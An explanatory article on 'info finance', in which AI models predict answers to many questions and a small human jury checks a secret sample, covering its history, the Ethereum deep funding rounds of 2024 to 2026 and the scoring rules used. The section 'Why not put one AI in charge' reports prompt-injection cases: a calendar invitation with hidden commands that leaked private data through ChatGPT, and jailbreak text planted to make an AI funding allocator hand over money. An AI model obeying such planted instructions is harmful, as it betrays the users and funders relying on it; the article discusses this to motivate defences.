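# Info finance: AI models predict the answers, a small human jury checks a sample

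## What the design is and where it came from

Info finance is an approach to market design in which the designer picks a fact worth knowing, then builds a market that pays people, or their software, for revealing it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, introduced the term in November 2024. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together and that can hold money and run programs. One branch of info finance, distilled human judgement, deals with questions that no measurement can answer, such as how much credit each of several thousand software projects deserves. AI models answer all the questions, and a human jury answers a few of them to determine which models earn money and which models' answers take effect.

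Human attention is the scarce resource. A jury that people trust is slow and expensive, and the list of questions can be very long. If a juror needs ten minutes for a careful answer, a million questions would take about 167,000 hours, or more than eighty years of full-time work. Some organisations run short of attention with far fewer questions. Buterin (2024) observed in *From Prediction Markets to Information Finance* that decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which hold a treasury on a blockchain and vote on how to spend it, put so many decisions to their members that most don't take part. Power then shifts to a few delegates, or an attacker wins a vote that hardly anyone attends. More recently, Buterin has called limited attention the core weakness of DAOs and of democratic systems in general, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized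 governance*.

### The basic loop

In its simplest form the design is a contest.

1. An organiser publishes the full list of questions.
2. Model builders each enter a submission, which is a complete list of answers. A builder may use a language model, a formula, personal opinion or a mixture.
3. Jurors answer a small part of the list, the judged sample. The builders do not know which questions it contains.
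4. The organiser compares every submission with the jury's answers on the judged sample.
5. The builders who came closest receive the prize money, and their answers take effect across the whole list, including the questions that no juror ever saw.

Devansh Mehta, who leads the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and public goods, explains the design using the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but only gets through 100. Many AI models grade all 1,000. The model whose grades best match the teacher's on her 100 then supplies the grades for all 1,000.

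The design relies heavily on keeping secret which 100 assignments the teacher graded. If builders knew, they could match her judgment on those and favour whomever they liked on the other 900. Because they don't know, they have to treat every assignment as one she may have read.

Her influence over the other 900 is still indirect, because she only chooses among gradings others have written. If every model gives an essay a B, it gets a B whichever model wins. Her sample matters only where the models disagree, and only if 100 grades are enough to tell a better model from a worse one. She also has some influence before the contest starts, since builders who want the prize will study what she likes and tune their models to it. The central question about the design is how much control these two kinds of influence give her.

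### Why small markets need cheap forecasters

The same loop can run as a prediction market. People in such a market bet on an event by buying yes-no contracts, and their trading produces a running estimate of how likely the event is, as the host explains in the Cato Institute's *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*. If a contract that pays $1 when a bill passes trades at 60 cents, the price implies about a 60% chance of passage. A trader who puts the chance at 75% expects to gain 15 cents per contract, and her buying pushes the price towards her estimate. Anyone can read the price without betting. In distilled human judgement, traders bet on what verdict the jury would give on a question, and the price is used in place of the verdict if the jury never considers the question.

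Human traders have little reason to bother with most questions of this kind. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Info Finance* (2024) quotes two reasons from Buterin's essay: a skilled trader will not write a detailed analysis to earn a few hundred dollars, and obscure questions attract too few naive traders for skilled ones to profit from, so somebody has to subsidise the market. Buterin expects AI to remove the first obstacle and shrink the second. A model can read a project's documentation for very little money, and he thinks markets could then give "reasonably high-quality info" on as little as $10 of trading. They would still need a subsidy, and even one dollar per question would cost a million dollars over a million questions, which makes sense only if the answers govern much more money than that.

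### The difference from futarchy

Distilled human judgement is easy to confuse with futarchy, a form of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposed. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000), Hanson suggested that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and speculators bet on which policies would raise it. Futarchy depends on decision markets, which Hanson describes in *Futarchy*, an interview with Hanania, as prediction markets about the consequences of a particular decision.

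The version of a decision market that Buterin describes has three prices. Suppose the choice is between A and B, and M measures success. Traders price the chance that A wins the vote, a contract that pays M if A wins and nothing otherwise, and a matching contract for B. Dividing each contract's price by the chance that its option wins gives the expected M under that option. If A has a 40% chance of winning and its contract costs 32, the expected M under A is 80. If B has the remaining 60% chance and its contract costs 42, the expected M under B is 70, so A looks better even though its contract costs less.

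In futarchy, bets are settled by measuring M later, while in distilled human judgement they are settled by the jury's opinion. The design can therefore be used where no M exists, such as for judging how much credit a compression library deserved for Ethereum's success, which nobody will ever be able to measure. But it also removes an outside check. A futarchy trader who notices that everyone overrates a policy can profit when M is measured, whereas a model builder who notices that the jury overrates a project profits by overrating it too.

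### From comment moderation to money

Buterin sketched the mechanism nine years before he named it. *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets* (Buterin, 2015), which credits Vlad Zamfir with many of the ideas, describes a version of Reddit on which upvotes and downvotes are bets. Anyone who writes a comment has to place the first bet, that the comment is good. For 99% of comments, the bets only determine how prominently the site displays them. A panel scores the other 1%, and the scores settle the bets. The stakes could be as small as ten cents. Buterin also imagined a search engine to which anyone could add a ranking algorithm and earn money only if it worked, which is already close to a contest among models.

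Others reached similar designs while looking for ways to moderate online discussions. Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, proposed having a trusted moderator judge a limited number of comments and training a machine learning model on those judgements to predict the rest. His proposal didn't use a market. In the same month, Dai (2016), in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, took up the idea of betting on moderators' decisions.

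*Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (Buterin, 2018) is the clearest early statement of the design. It calls the moderating authority Doug, who is slow, may be asleep, and has time for fewer than 0.01% of posts. Users bet on what Doug would decide about each post, and software hides posts with more money against them than for them. If Doug reviews a post, the losers pay the winners; otherwise, everyone gets their stake back. Scott Alexander described the scheme on Astral Codex Ten and concluded that he could ban heavily downvoted posts automatically and that one person could moderate an enormous site. A reader of the original post suggested having AI agents compete to make the predictions, so that Doug could remain inactive.

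In the same post, Buterin warned that Doug can bet on his own verdicts, which is a reason to replace him with a larger group whose members cannot easily conspire. He also warned that the scheme suits only clear cases such as spam and scams. For anything more subjective, he wrote, votes should record what the community thinks, which bets on a moderator's opinion do not do.

Also in 2018, Ozzie Gooen generalised the idea under the name "prediction-augmented evaluation". His example is Samantha, a reviewer who scores research papers from 1 to 10 and whom many people trust. Forecasters predict her scores for 100 papers over a month, and she then reviews ten chosen at random. Because she reviews so few, she can spend 40 hours on a paper where an ordinary reviewer spends four. Gooen expected humans to do the forecasting at first and machine learning systems to join once there were enough predictions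 to train them on. He doubted that formal markets could handle thousands of questions and preferred to collect forecasts and pay for accuracy, which is how the contest version works. He also warned that forecasters who write arguments for Samantha to read may speed up her work but may also bias her.

By November 2024, Buterin was crediting Hanson with the core of the scheme. A community has a way of judging that it trusts but that takes too much time or money to use often. It opens a market on the result this method would give, uses the method in perhaps 0.01% of cases, chosen at random or by betting volume, and pays traders according to the results. The word "distilled" comes from machine learning, where engineers distil a large model by training a smaller one, which needs less computing power, to reproduce its answers. Buterin's suggested uses now included DAO votes and dividing money among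 open-source projects, and the second became deep funding.

He had ruled out subjective questions like these in 2018. The main change by 2024 was in the assumption about the judge. Doug, the judge in 2018, was a convenient assumption, while the 2024 essay calls for a process that the whole community already accepts as legitimate. If a jury represents the community, predicting the jury comes close to predicting the community, and the 2018 objection applies only to the extent that the jury is unrepresentative.

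### Why not put one AI in charge

In February 2025, Buterin argued against a simpler system that would give one capable model the treasury and a page of instructions. The title of his essay, "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel", became the slogan for the approach. He judged the single model by four tests of credible neutrality, his term for a mechanism that people can see does not favour anyone in advance: the rules should not name particular people or outcomes, anyone should be able to read them and verify that they ran as written, they should be simple, and they should seldom change. A large language model fails all four because training leaves it with preferences that nobody chose and few can detect, publishing its weights does not explain what it has learned, it is very complicated, and its developer replaces it every few months. Buterin would rather use a short set of rules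 as the mechanism and let AIs participate under those rules, joining and leaving freely.

The rules of the contest pass these tests better than a model does. The jury does less well on them because somebody has to pick its members, so the design shifts some trust from the model to whoever picks the jury.

His second argument is that an AI in charge of funding would be open to attack. In September 2025 Eito Miyamura, a co-founder of the company EdisonWatch, showed that an attacker who had only a victim's email address could send a calendar invitation with hidden commands and trick ChatGPT into giving up private data. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reproduces a post in which Buterin applied the lesson to public funding. He warned that if an AI hands out the money, people will plant a jailbreak (text that makes a model drop its instructions) plus "gimme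 all the money" wherever they can. Richardson (2025), in *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative*, quotes his argument that the open contest draws on many different models at once and gives both the people who submit them and outside speculators a reason to look for such tricks and correct them.

This is a good argument against a single fixed model, but it is weaker than it seems. Many submissions may use the same two or three commercial language models and be skewed by the same planted text. Filtering out that text also earns a builder extra only if the jury judges an affected question. If five of 1,000 projects plant instructions and the jury judges 100 projects at random, there is about a 59% chance that it judges none of the five and the builder earns nothing extra.

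One could also ask five AI systems the same question and take the median, with no contest or market. This would limit the effect of an attack on any one system and be much cheaper to run, but the result would have no connection to what the jury wants. If all five models shared a bias toward famous projects, nothing would correct it, whereas a contest at least offers money to the builder who does.

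Buterin has since applied the same distrust of a single AI well beyond grants. In the talk *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) objected to a future in which data centres everywhere run copies of one system. In December 2026, he argued against a plan for one supposedly safe AI company to seek a decisive lead over the rest, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*.

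### Is checking easier than solving?

Buterin's February 2025 essay justifies the small human role on the grounds that answers are easier to check than to find. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two. In the same way, he argues, an open market of AIs can find the answers while people do the much lighter work of checking them.

The claim is plainly true for sudoku because the rules are complete and written down. The checker confirms that every row, column and box contains the digits 1 to 9 once. Two careful checkers never disagree, and neither needs to know how the solver found the answer. Computer-checked proofs about software share this advantage only in part. *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* (2018) points out that a program is correct only relative to its specification, the written list of what it should do, and that this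 list starts as an idea in a fallible human brain. The checker can confirm that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification describes what people wanted.

There is no list to check against when dividing credit between software projects. To judge whether one library matters more than another, and by how many times, a juror or a model must learn what both libraries do, think about what would happen without them, and decide what "matters" means. In the basic loop, the juror answers the question without seeing any submission, and the organiser compares the numbers afterwards, so checking is no quicker than solving. Questions of value are harder still, because two well-informed jurors may disagree without either having made a mistake.

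Checking an answer is still sometimes easier than producing one. If a model's builder writes that a project stopped using a certain library two years ago, a juror who might never have thought to look can confirm it in the code within minutes. People can also spot an absurd result, such as a trivial package getting more credit than a compiler, even if they couldn't work out a good division of credit themselves. But in both cases the juror has to see the model's work, which raises Gooen's worry about bias again.

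The dependable saving in work comes from sampling. The teacher grades 100 assignments instead of 1,000, and each one still takes her as long as before. Gooen's Samantha even spends ten times longer on a paper than an ordinary reviewer would. Sudoku is not a precedent for sampling, because whoever checks a grid checks all of it and has nothing left to infer. A jury that has answered a tenth of the questions knows how well each model did on those questions and has to infer how well it did on the rest.

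## The Ethereum deep funding rounds, 2024 to 2026

Deep funding uses distilled human judgement to divide credit and money among the open-source projects behind Ethereum. Buterin launched it in December 2024 with a $250,000 sponsorship. According to *DeepFunding*, an overview by Gitcoin, which runs grant rounds for Ethereum projects, $170,000 of this was for the software projects. The rest, almost a third, was for the people making predictions, with $40,000 for the model that best matched the jury and $40,000 for the best models with published code.

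The organisers expected to finish within three months. *deep funding*, an article about the launch, gives 12 December for the data release, 20 January for a sample of jury answers, 20 February for the deadline and 27 February for the results. The first contest to be settled by a jury closed in the autumn of 2025 and had far fewer questions.

### The dependency graph

Most programs rely on code that other people wrote. A messaging app usually uses a library for encryption, and that library may use others. Developers list these dependencies in machine-readable files, so anyone can draw a graph of which project uses which. The organisers began with 11 clients, the programs that Ethereum's computers run to process transactions and agree on their order. They followed the dependencies for two steps and found more than 40,000 links. For each link, somebody has to estimate how much of the credit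 for one project belongs to the project it depends on.

*Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, defines the weights on this graph. A seed repository is a code project credited directly for its value to Ethereum. Its weight is its share of the total credit, so the weights of all seed repositories add up to 1. Each seed repository keeps a share of its credit, called its originality score, and the rest goes to its dependencies, whose weights within that seed repository also add up to 1. Brave, a browser built on Chromium, might have an originality score of 0.2, while Solidity, a programming language whose developers try to use few dependencies, might score 0.8.

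If a round has M dollars to give away, a dependency *d* of a seed repository *s* receives

M × (weight of *s*) × (1 − originality of *s*) × (weight of *d* within *s*),

added up over all the seed repositories that use it. Errors carry through the multiplication. If *s* gets twice the weight it deserves, so does everything it passes on.

Drawing the graph was harder than the organisers expected. Some maintainers complained that it left out their core dependencies, and others said it was full of irrelevant ones. Whoever draws the graph decides who can receive money before any model or juror is involved.

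### Two contests without a jury

The Deep Funding team started with a contest on old data. Entrants predicted how much money open-source projects had received from four funders, including Gitcoin, between 2019 and 2024. The team offered $20,000 in prizes and received 15 submissions.

In the next contest, in April 2025, model builders predicted how much each project would get from Gitcoin's 23rd grant round, GG23, which was about to divide $1.5 million. They had 36 hours to study the final list of projects and make their predictions, because applications closed at midnight on 31 March and donations opened at noon on 2 April. Eleven submitted valid predictions. Gitcoin and the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, jointly funded the $10,000 in prizes.

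*GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports the scores as root mean squared errors, which count large misses more heavily than small ones. The data scientist David Gasquez won with 0.016, ahead of Omniacs DAO with 0.0173 and Limonada with 0.018. The last-place entry scored 0.034. An executive at Pond, the platform that ran the contest, estimated that a model with no useful features would score about 0.04, which is a baseline about 2.5 times Gasquez's error.

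A blind guess is easy to beat, however. The winning models relied on how many people had given to each project in the past, how much they gave, and how people talked about the project online, so much of their success may simply reflect popular projects staying popular. A better test would compare the models with a rule that gives every returning project its previous share, but the retrospective contains no such comparison.

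The organisers nevertheless suggested several uses for the models. A winning model could estimate what a project would have received in a round it never entered. Operators could look for fake donors where the predictions and results differed widely. If an attack ruined a round, they could pay out according to the model's list instead. In the comments, one organiser added that a project might do well with donors but badly with the models because it was popular but not effective. That seems optimistic, since the models learned from donations and had no separate measure of effectiveness.

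The organisers also admitted they had no rule for choosing between the competing lists, and that operators might pick whichever one favoured people they knew. If operators choose after seeing all the lists, humans keep much of the control, but the operators hold it rather than the donors or the jury. Another commenter said they had seen no demand for simulated rounds and doubted anyone would pay for them. An organiser replied that funding had dried up, which made the idea hard to test.

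### The trial on 45 repositories

For its first contest with a jury, the team planned to have entrants supply 15,000 weights for about 5,000 repositories. The weights from the model closest to the jury would determine how the $170,000 was divided. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding* describes a leaderboard based on 500 spot checks by jurors. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, a forum thread for entrants, the organisers announced $30,000 in prizes, another $20,000 for people who improved the contest's design, and a deadline of 30 June 2025.

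The contest that finished that autumn covered just 45 repositories, and entrants had to submit only their weights relative to Ethereum. The repositories belonged to three groups of developers: Protocol Guild, Argot Collective and the Dev Tools Guild. Jurors compared repositories in pairs, stating which mattered more to Ethereum and how many times more. *Gitcoin OSS Domain* reports that the Ethereum Foundation contributed $25,000 to the contest.

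Model builders submitted 30 entries. At the same time, they and other traders could bet on the jury's verdict in a prediction market run by the company Seer. Yeung and colleagues wanted a market partly because every bet costs money, which discourages people from entering many slightly different models in the hope that one gets lucky, as they can in a contest. Traders can also bet on only the few repositories they know well, whereas contestants have to give a weight to every repository. Yeung and colleagues also hoped that a market could run repeatedly with little work from the organisers.

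Traders bet over $10,000 on their predictions, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a status report on the round that followed. The organisers gave ten model builders a subsidy to trade with. Five of them made a profit and three made a small loss, which the organisers welcomed as a sign that a market can reward people for accurate judgement. But the organisers had also supplied about $44,000 of liquidity, money that stands ready to trade with anyone, and got only about $38,000 back. Apart from fees, the traders as a group gained the difference of about $6,000, so it would have been surprising if nobody had made a profit.

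The organisers regard the $6,000 as the price of the information. They note that this assumes the final prices were closer to the jury's opinion than the starting weights were, but the status report has no figures to show it. They also found that prices hardly moved when there was too much liquidity and swung wildly when there was too little. A project's grant could therefore depend on a technical setting unrelated to its merits.

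Reported counts of the jurors' comparisons vary. Two entrants, Gasquez and duemelin, wrote in the contest's forum thread about the data they received, and the organisers gave their own figures.

| Count | Who gives it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | The organisers, in the status report | All the expert comparisons in the trial |
| 600 | The same report, further down | The trial dataset to which it links |
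| 628 | An organiser, replying to a question under the report | The public file of trial data |
| 407 | Gasquez, and the same organiser | Comparisons for training and for the public leaderboard |
| 374 | duemelin | Training comparisons in which both repositories were among the 45 |

The organiser explained that the 407 comparisons exclude those used to decide the final ranking, which implies that about 221 were used for that. The team was also holding some back for the next contest, and these may account for the rest of the 700. Gasquez's write-up also lists 612 comparisons, but AI models made those.

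Gasquez had nine language models, including GPT-5 and Claude, compare the repositories in pairs with the help of web searches. Weights based on their answers, without any from jurors, held first place on the public leaderboard for most of the contest. Adding the jurors' comparisons did not improve his score, which suggests that the jurors' answers mostly agreed with the models'.

However, Gasquez also calculated that a simple formula fitted to the jurors' published comparisons, using no information about the software itself, would have reached the top three. If both methods do about equally well, the contest provides little evidence about which kind of model should make decisions. The contest also didn't test the design's main promise, which is to extend human judgement to questions that no human has answered. The published comparisons covered 321 different pairs, about 30% of all possible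 pairs, and included every repository on the list, so the organisers could have calculated all 45 weights from the jurors' answers without the models.

Some entrants found the public leaderboard misleading. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, kwachunling reported that a neural network in the provisional top ten earned no points in the final ranking. A team that joined five hours before the deadline took first place for a while with a basic fit to the published data, and was surprised that nobody else had tried it. The same team complained about how the organisers had divided the jurors' answers between training and testing. The rules promised the same proportions for every juror, but one juror's answers were split eight to two and another's about half and half. The team did not allege manipulation, but whoever divides the answers can influence which model wins.

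A committee later awarded $2,000 each to five entrants for their write-ups, which it judged mainly on insight. It also gave a special $500 prize to Allan Niemerg, who had built an AI persona for each juror. Leaderboard performance earned separate prizes.

It is less clear whether the trial also paid the software projects. The status report says the winning model's predictions were used to divide funds among the repositories through Drips, a payment service, but gives no amount. But elsewhere it calls the next round the first use of deep funding to distribute money. *Deep Funding* (Owocki, 2026) says the initial pilot allocated $170,000.

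### Three linked markets in Gitcoin Grants 24

The largest deep funding round so far was part of Gitcoin Grants 24 (GG24), which had over $1.8 million for six areas of work, according to Gitcoin's *GG24 Domains and Allocations*. Gitcoin and the Ethereum Foundation set aside $350,000 for developer tools and infrastructure, to be distributed through deep funding. Another $200,000 in the same area went through quadratic funding, which matches people's donations by a formula that favours projects with many donors. Deep funding was supposed to reward projects for what experts think of their code instead.

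Mehta, Lesaege and Niemerg operated the round. They used the winning model from the trial to help choose 98 repositories and to set the starting weights, and added deep funding's own repository by hand. They judged repositories rather than organisations, so how a team stored its code could matter a great deal. Grow the Pie, an analytics dashboard, had its code spread over three repositories, and none of them qualified in GG24. Yeung and colleagues had previously complained that another funder once gave the dashboard as much as it gave the whole of Protocol Guild, which represents Ethereum's client developers.

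Three markets, one for each kind of weight on the graph, determined where the money would go.

- In the seed market, traders bet on each repository's share of the credit for Ethereum. The 98 prices add up to 1.
- In the originality market, they bet on how much of its credit each seed repository should keep, between 0 and 1.
- In the dependency market, they bet on how each seed repository's dependencies should share the remainder.

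The operators illustrate this with go-ethereum, one of the clients. If its price in the seed market is 0.1, it gets 10% of the $350,000, or $35,000. If its originality score is 0.8, it keeps $28,000 and passes on $7,000 to its dependencies. A library with a weight of 0.05 among them would receive $350, plus anything it earned through other seed repositories.

The actual prices were much lower than in this example. At the time of the status report, foundry, a set of developer tools, led with 3.3%, followed by go-ethereum with 3.1%. With the same originality score of 0.8, go-ethereum would have kept $8,680 and passed $2,170 on to its dependencies. The contest's dependency list contained 3,677 entries for 83 seed repositories, an average of 44 each, so a typical dependency of go-ethereum might have received about $50. The operators wondered how many of the roughly 3,000 recipients would bother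 to claim their money.

These prices also conflict with the report's statement that the top ten repositories receive more money than the bottom ninety. If the leader has 3.3% and the runner-up 3.1%, the top ten can have at most 31.2%. In the trial, duemelin's fit to the jurors' comparisons had given go-ethereum 15.7% and the repository of proposed changes to Ethereum 16.8%. The GG24 list was twice as long, which would lower everyone's share, but that probably doesn't explain a fivefold drop for go-ethereum. More likely, market prices did not yet reflect how strongly jurors favour a few core projects.

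By then traders had placed only $1,500 in trades, or 43 cents for every $100 of grants. Spread over the 98 seed weights, 98 originality scores and 3,677 dependency weights, that is less than 40 cents per question, far below the $10 that Buterin had hoped would be enough. To attract more trading, Seer offered credits to model builders who did well. They could keep any profit and, if they lost, had to return only what was left. This made it cheaper to take part, but traders using credits could not lose their own money.

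There were also few human judgements. About 50 evaluators had made about 500: 200 comparisons of seed repositories, 50 originality scores and 240 judgements on dependencies. The work was unpaid and open to anyone with an ENS name, a readable name for an Ethereum account. The operators asked each person for ten seed comparisons and three originality scores, at 2 to 20 minutes per question. If all 50 had done this, they would have produced 500 comparisons and 150 originality scores, but some may have judged only dependencies.

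Three people, Andrew Coathup, Conor Svenson and Mehta, would read the evaluators' explanations and accept only the comparisons with strong reasoning. The operators called this a stopgap and acknowledged that the committee "holds significant power". On its page for the round, Gitcoin also reserved the right to replace market prices with a human judgement if the operators suspected manipulation or if prices moved too wildly. These rules give people a good deal of control over the result, but a few organisers hold most of it, not the 50 evaluators.

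### From March 2026 onwards

In March 2026, after the GG23 retrospective appeared, Buterin said he liked that deep funding rewards merit instead of spreading money evenly, and that it uses AI while leaving humans in charge (Live Bitcoin News, *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*). But he thought the design had a "stable era" feel, because it assumes that a large community agrees to put its money into a single mechanism. He no longer thought this suited the times. He encouraged Mehta to keep refining the design.

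His point is more about politics than accuracy. Even if a deep funding market predicted its jury perfectly, it would be useful only to funders who had agreed in advance to follow that jury. The organiser who answered comments on the GG23 retrospective concluded that, in a more chaotic era, models could generate several lists and funders could choose among them. Funders would accept this more readily because they wouldn't have to give up control, but a jury's sample would no longer decide whose answers take effect.

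A new contest ran on Pond alongside the GG24 markets. Gitcoin budgeted $25,000 for Pond to hold it, and the organisers promised $10,000 for write-ups in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. This time, models had to go beyond the jury's answers. One entrant counted 627 comparisons left over from the trial and found that they covered only 43 of the 98 repositories. Another had 162 labelled examples for learning the dependency weights, according to a later post in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*.

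On 3 June 2026, the organisers published the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 repositories. An entrant called Achankun, who had spent three months reducing an error score from 0.43 to 0.26, copied the 50 weights into a submission and gave the other 48 repositories almost nothing. As Achankun explained in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the error fell to practically zero and the submission topped the public leaderboard. If the submission had determined the grants, nearly half of the projects would have received less than a cent. In GG24, however, market prices set the grants, and the jury's unpublished answers were to settle the contest. The episode shows why the judged sample has to stay secret.

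Other entrants did learn something about the jurors from the published weights. One of them, i-anasop, tested whether jurors gave more weight to projects that more of the other projects depend on. The correlation was −0.13, so there was almost no relationship. Jurors gave the highest weights to clients and technical specifications, which few other programs import, and only moderate weights to heavily used cryptography libraries. At least in this case, the jury's answers contained information that a model relying on the dependency graph alone would have missed.

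The contest for seed weights closed on 19 June 2026. The entrant in third place on the public leaderboard had kept the 50 published weights and properly estimated the other 48. The final ranking was still pending when this entrant posted a write-up. A Gitcoin forum listing shows new posts in the forum thread as late as 26 November.

The operators had said that the markets would settle and the grants would become final at the end of GG25, Gitcoin's next round. Gitcoin planned GG25 for the second quarter of 2026 as a smaller test with a single theme and mostly outside money, and the operators did not know whether it would include deep funding. Gitcoin's overview of GG24 gives the amounts that several other programmes paid out. For deep funding, it lists the $350,000 budget, the 98 repositories and the evaluations, but no payments.

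## How submitted answers are scored against the jury

A contest needs one rule for measuring how far each submission is from the jury's answers, and another for turning those distances into prizes and grants. The organisers choose both rules, and their choice can change which projects receive money even when the jurors' answers stay the same.

### The penalty for one answer

A juror states a multiplier for a pair of projects. A submission contains only weights, but the ratio of any two weights implies a multiplier. For example, a submission that gives A 6% and B 3% implies that A is worth twice as much as B.

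In the trial, as duemelin explained, the score was the mean squared gap between the logarithms of the two ratios. If a juror says that A is worth *r* times B, the penalty for that comparison is

(ln(weight of A ÷ weight of B) − ln *r*)²

and the lowest average wins. Suppose the juror says four times.

| What the submission implies | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A is worth 4 times B | 0 |
| A is worth 5 times B | 0.05 |
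| A is worth 2 times B | 0.48 |
| A is worth 8 times B | 0.48 |
| B is worth 2 times A | 4.32 |

Because the scoring uses logarithms, a submission that implies half the juror's figure gets the same penalty as one that implies double. Without logarithms, the penalty for implying 200 when the juror said 400 would be 10,000 times as large as the penalty for implying 2 when the juror said 4.

The jurors' answers conflicted, so no list of weights could have come close to a perfect score, and contestants could not control a large part of their scores. Duemelin searched for the weights with the lowest possible penalty on 374 of the jurors' comparisons, and the average penalty was still 4.22. That corresponds to missing a juror's ratio by a factor of almost eight, although a few extreme answers probably account for much of that penalty.

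### One juror's 999

Jurors could choose any multiplier from 1 to 1024, according to *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), which covers 611 judgements from the project's first months. Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' app, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that one juror rated Solidity 999 times as valuable as Remix, an online editor for Solidity programs.

A submission that puts Solidity at ten times Remix gets a penalty of 21.2 for this one comparison, as much as for 44 comparisons that are each wrong by a factor of two. A builder could improve the total score by moving weight to Solidity, even if that made many of the other answers slightly worse. When the organisers combined the juror's answer with all the others, Solidity's share of the funding came to about 25%. Niemerg points out that nobody knows whether the juror intended that result, because the app did not show jurors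 the consequences of their answers.

Gasquez measured this kind of influence by removing one juror at a time and recalculating the weights. Removing one juror's 17 comparisons, about 4% of the data, changed the weights by 34% on average. The next most influential juror made 23 comparisons, and removing those changed the weights by only 5%.

The usual remedy is Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. In the version in Fu and Narasimhan's *Huber Regression*, the penalty for a gap of size *u* is *u*² up to a threshold *M*, and 2*Mu* − *M*² beyond it. With a threshold of 1, the penalty for the 999 answer falls from 21.2 to 8.2. More importantly, an answer's pull on the weights stops growing once its gap passes the threshold. Under the squared penalty, the 999 answer pulls 6.6 times as hard as an answer that is wrong by a factor of two, compared with 1.4 times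 under Huber loss.

Suppose three jurors compare the same two projects and answer 2, 2 and 999. The ratio with the lowest squared penalty is 15.9, which is not close to any juror's answer. Huber loss with a threshold of 1 gives 3.3, but someone has to choose the threshold. One entrant's code in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* uses 1, with a suggested range of 0.5 to 2. Across that range, the combined ratio for these jurors rises from 2.6 to 5.4.

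### From scattered comparisons to one list

The organisers also need a single list of weights that represents the jury. They can calculate it as follows.

1. Give every project an unknown number, its log score.
2. For each comparison, subtract one project's log score from the other's. The result should be as close as possible to the logarithm of the juror's multiplier.
3. Find the log scores with the lowest total penalty, using either squared gaps or Huber loss.
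4. Raise *e* to the power of each log score, which makes every number positive.
5. Divide each number by the total, so that the weights sum to 1.

Suppose jurors say that A is worth 4 times B, B is worth 2 times C, and A is worth 4 times C. These answers conflict, since the first two imply that A is worth 8 times C. Using squared gaps spreads the conflict equally over the three answers. A becomes worth 3.2 times B and 5.0 times C, and B becomes worth 1.6 times C. The weights are 66% for A, 21% for B and 13% for C.

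Jurors don't have to compare every pair, because comparisons of A with B and B with C also give information about how A compares with C. But a chain of comparisons has to connect all the projects. If no chain links the clients to the libraries, the jury has given no opinion on how to divide money between the two groups.

The fitted weights are usually closer together than the jurors' answers imply. Niemerg found that the median multiplier jurors gave in the trial was 5, while the median ratio between projects after fitting was 1.8. He concluded that jurors exaggerate differences, but some of the gap may come from disagreement between jurors. If one juror says A is worth five times B and another says B is worth five times A, the fit gives A and B equal weight, even if neither juror exaggerated.

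Several contestants called this method a Bradley-Terry model, but the standard version uses different information. A Bradley-Terry model takes only the choices and estimates the probability that a juror will prefer A to B, which is

weight of A ÷ (weight of A + weight of B).

In a plain Bradley-Terry model, if A's weight is four times B's, jurors should choose A 80% of the time. The model infers the ratio from how often jurors choose A, while deep funding asks each juror to state it. If ten jurors all say that A is better by a factor of 1.1, the deep funding calculation gives a ratio of 1.1, but the Bradley-Terry model gives an infinite ratio because no juror chose B. One team in the trial noticed the mismatch and used a continuous version of the model, which fits the log ratios directly and adds a small penalty for extreme scores.

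The organisers considered dropping the multiplier and asking only which project matters more. They kept it, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, because they feared that simple choices would spread the money too evenly and favour teams that split their work into several repositories.

### Combining the submissions

Buterin proposes mixing the submissions, whereas the simplest contest uses only the best one. The organiser gives each submission a coefficient of zero or more, chosen so that the mix fits the jury's answers as closely as possible, then pays each builder a share of the prize equal to their coefficient. In Buterin's toy example, the best mix is 0.199 of Claude's list and 0.801 of Deepseek's. From a prize of $1,000, whoever entered Claude's list would receive $199 and whoever entered Deepseek's would receive $801. The mix also determines the grants. If Claude's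 list gave a library 30% and Deepseek's gave it 10%, the library would get about 14%.

There is some evidence that mixing improves the answers. Gasquez tried several final adjustments to his weights in the trial, and only mixing several lists improved his final score. In the GG24 contest for originality scores, Omniacs DAO got its best result by mixing its two best submissions, after more elaborate methods had stopped helping. But both entrants were mixing their own lists, and neither round tested Buterin's payment rule.

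Even with mixing, the jury is limited by what builders submit. If every list gives a project between 2% and 5%, no mix can give it 10%.

### Copies and near-copies

If a contest pays the five closest submissions, a builder has a reason to enter the same list five times. Buterin's rule removes that incentive. If the person who entered Deepseek's list enters an identical one under another name, Deepseek's answers still have a total weight of 0.801 in the best mix, however the organiser divides it between the two entries, so the builder earns nothing extra. A builder can still profit by copying a rival's list, because the copier may take part of the rival's share. To prevent this, the organiser has to keep submissions hidden until the deadline.

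Near-copies are a bigger problem. Suppose the jury answers two questions. Ann's list is off by 1, in logarithms, on the first and exactly right on the second. Bob's list is right on the first and off by 1 on the second. The best mix is half of each, so they split the prize equally.

Now Ann enters two variants of her list under other names. They are off by 0.8 and 1.2 on the first question, and she doesn't know which is better. The best mix leaves out her original and the worse variant, and gives the better one a coefficient of 0.61. Ann's share rises from 50% to 61% purely by luck, and the worse variant doesn't reduce it. Entering more variants improves her chances of a larger share.

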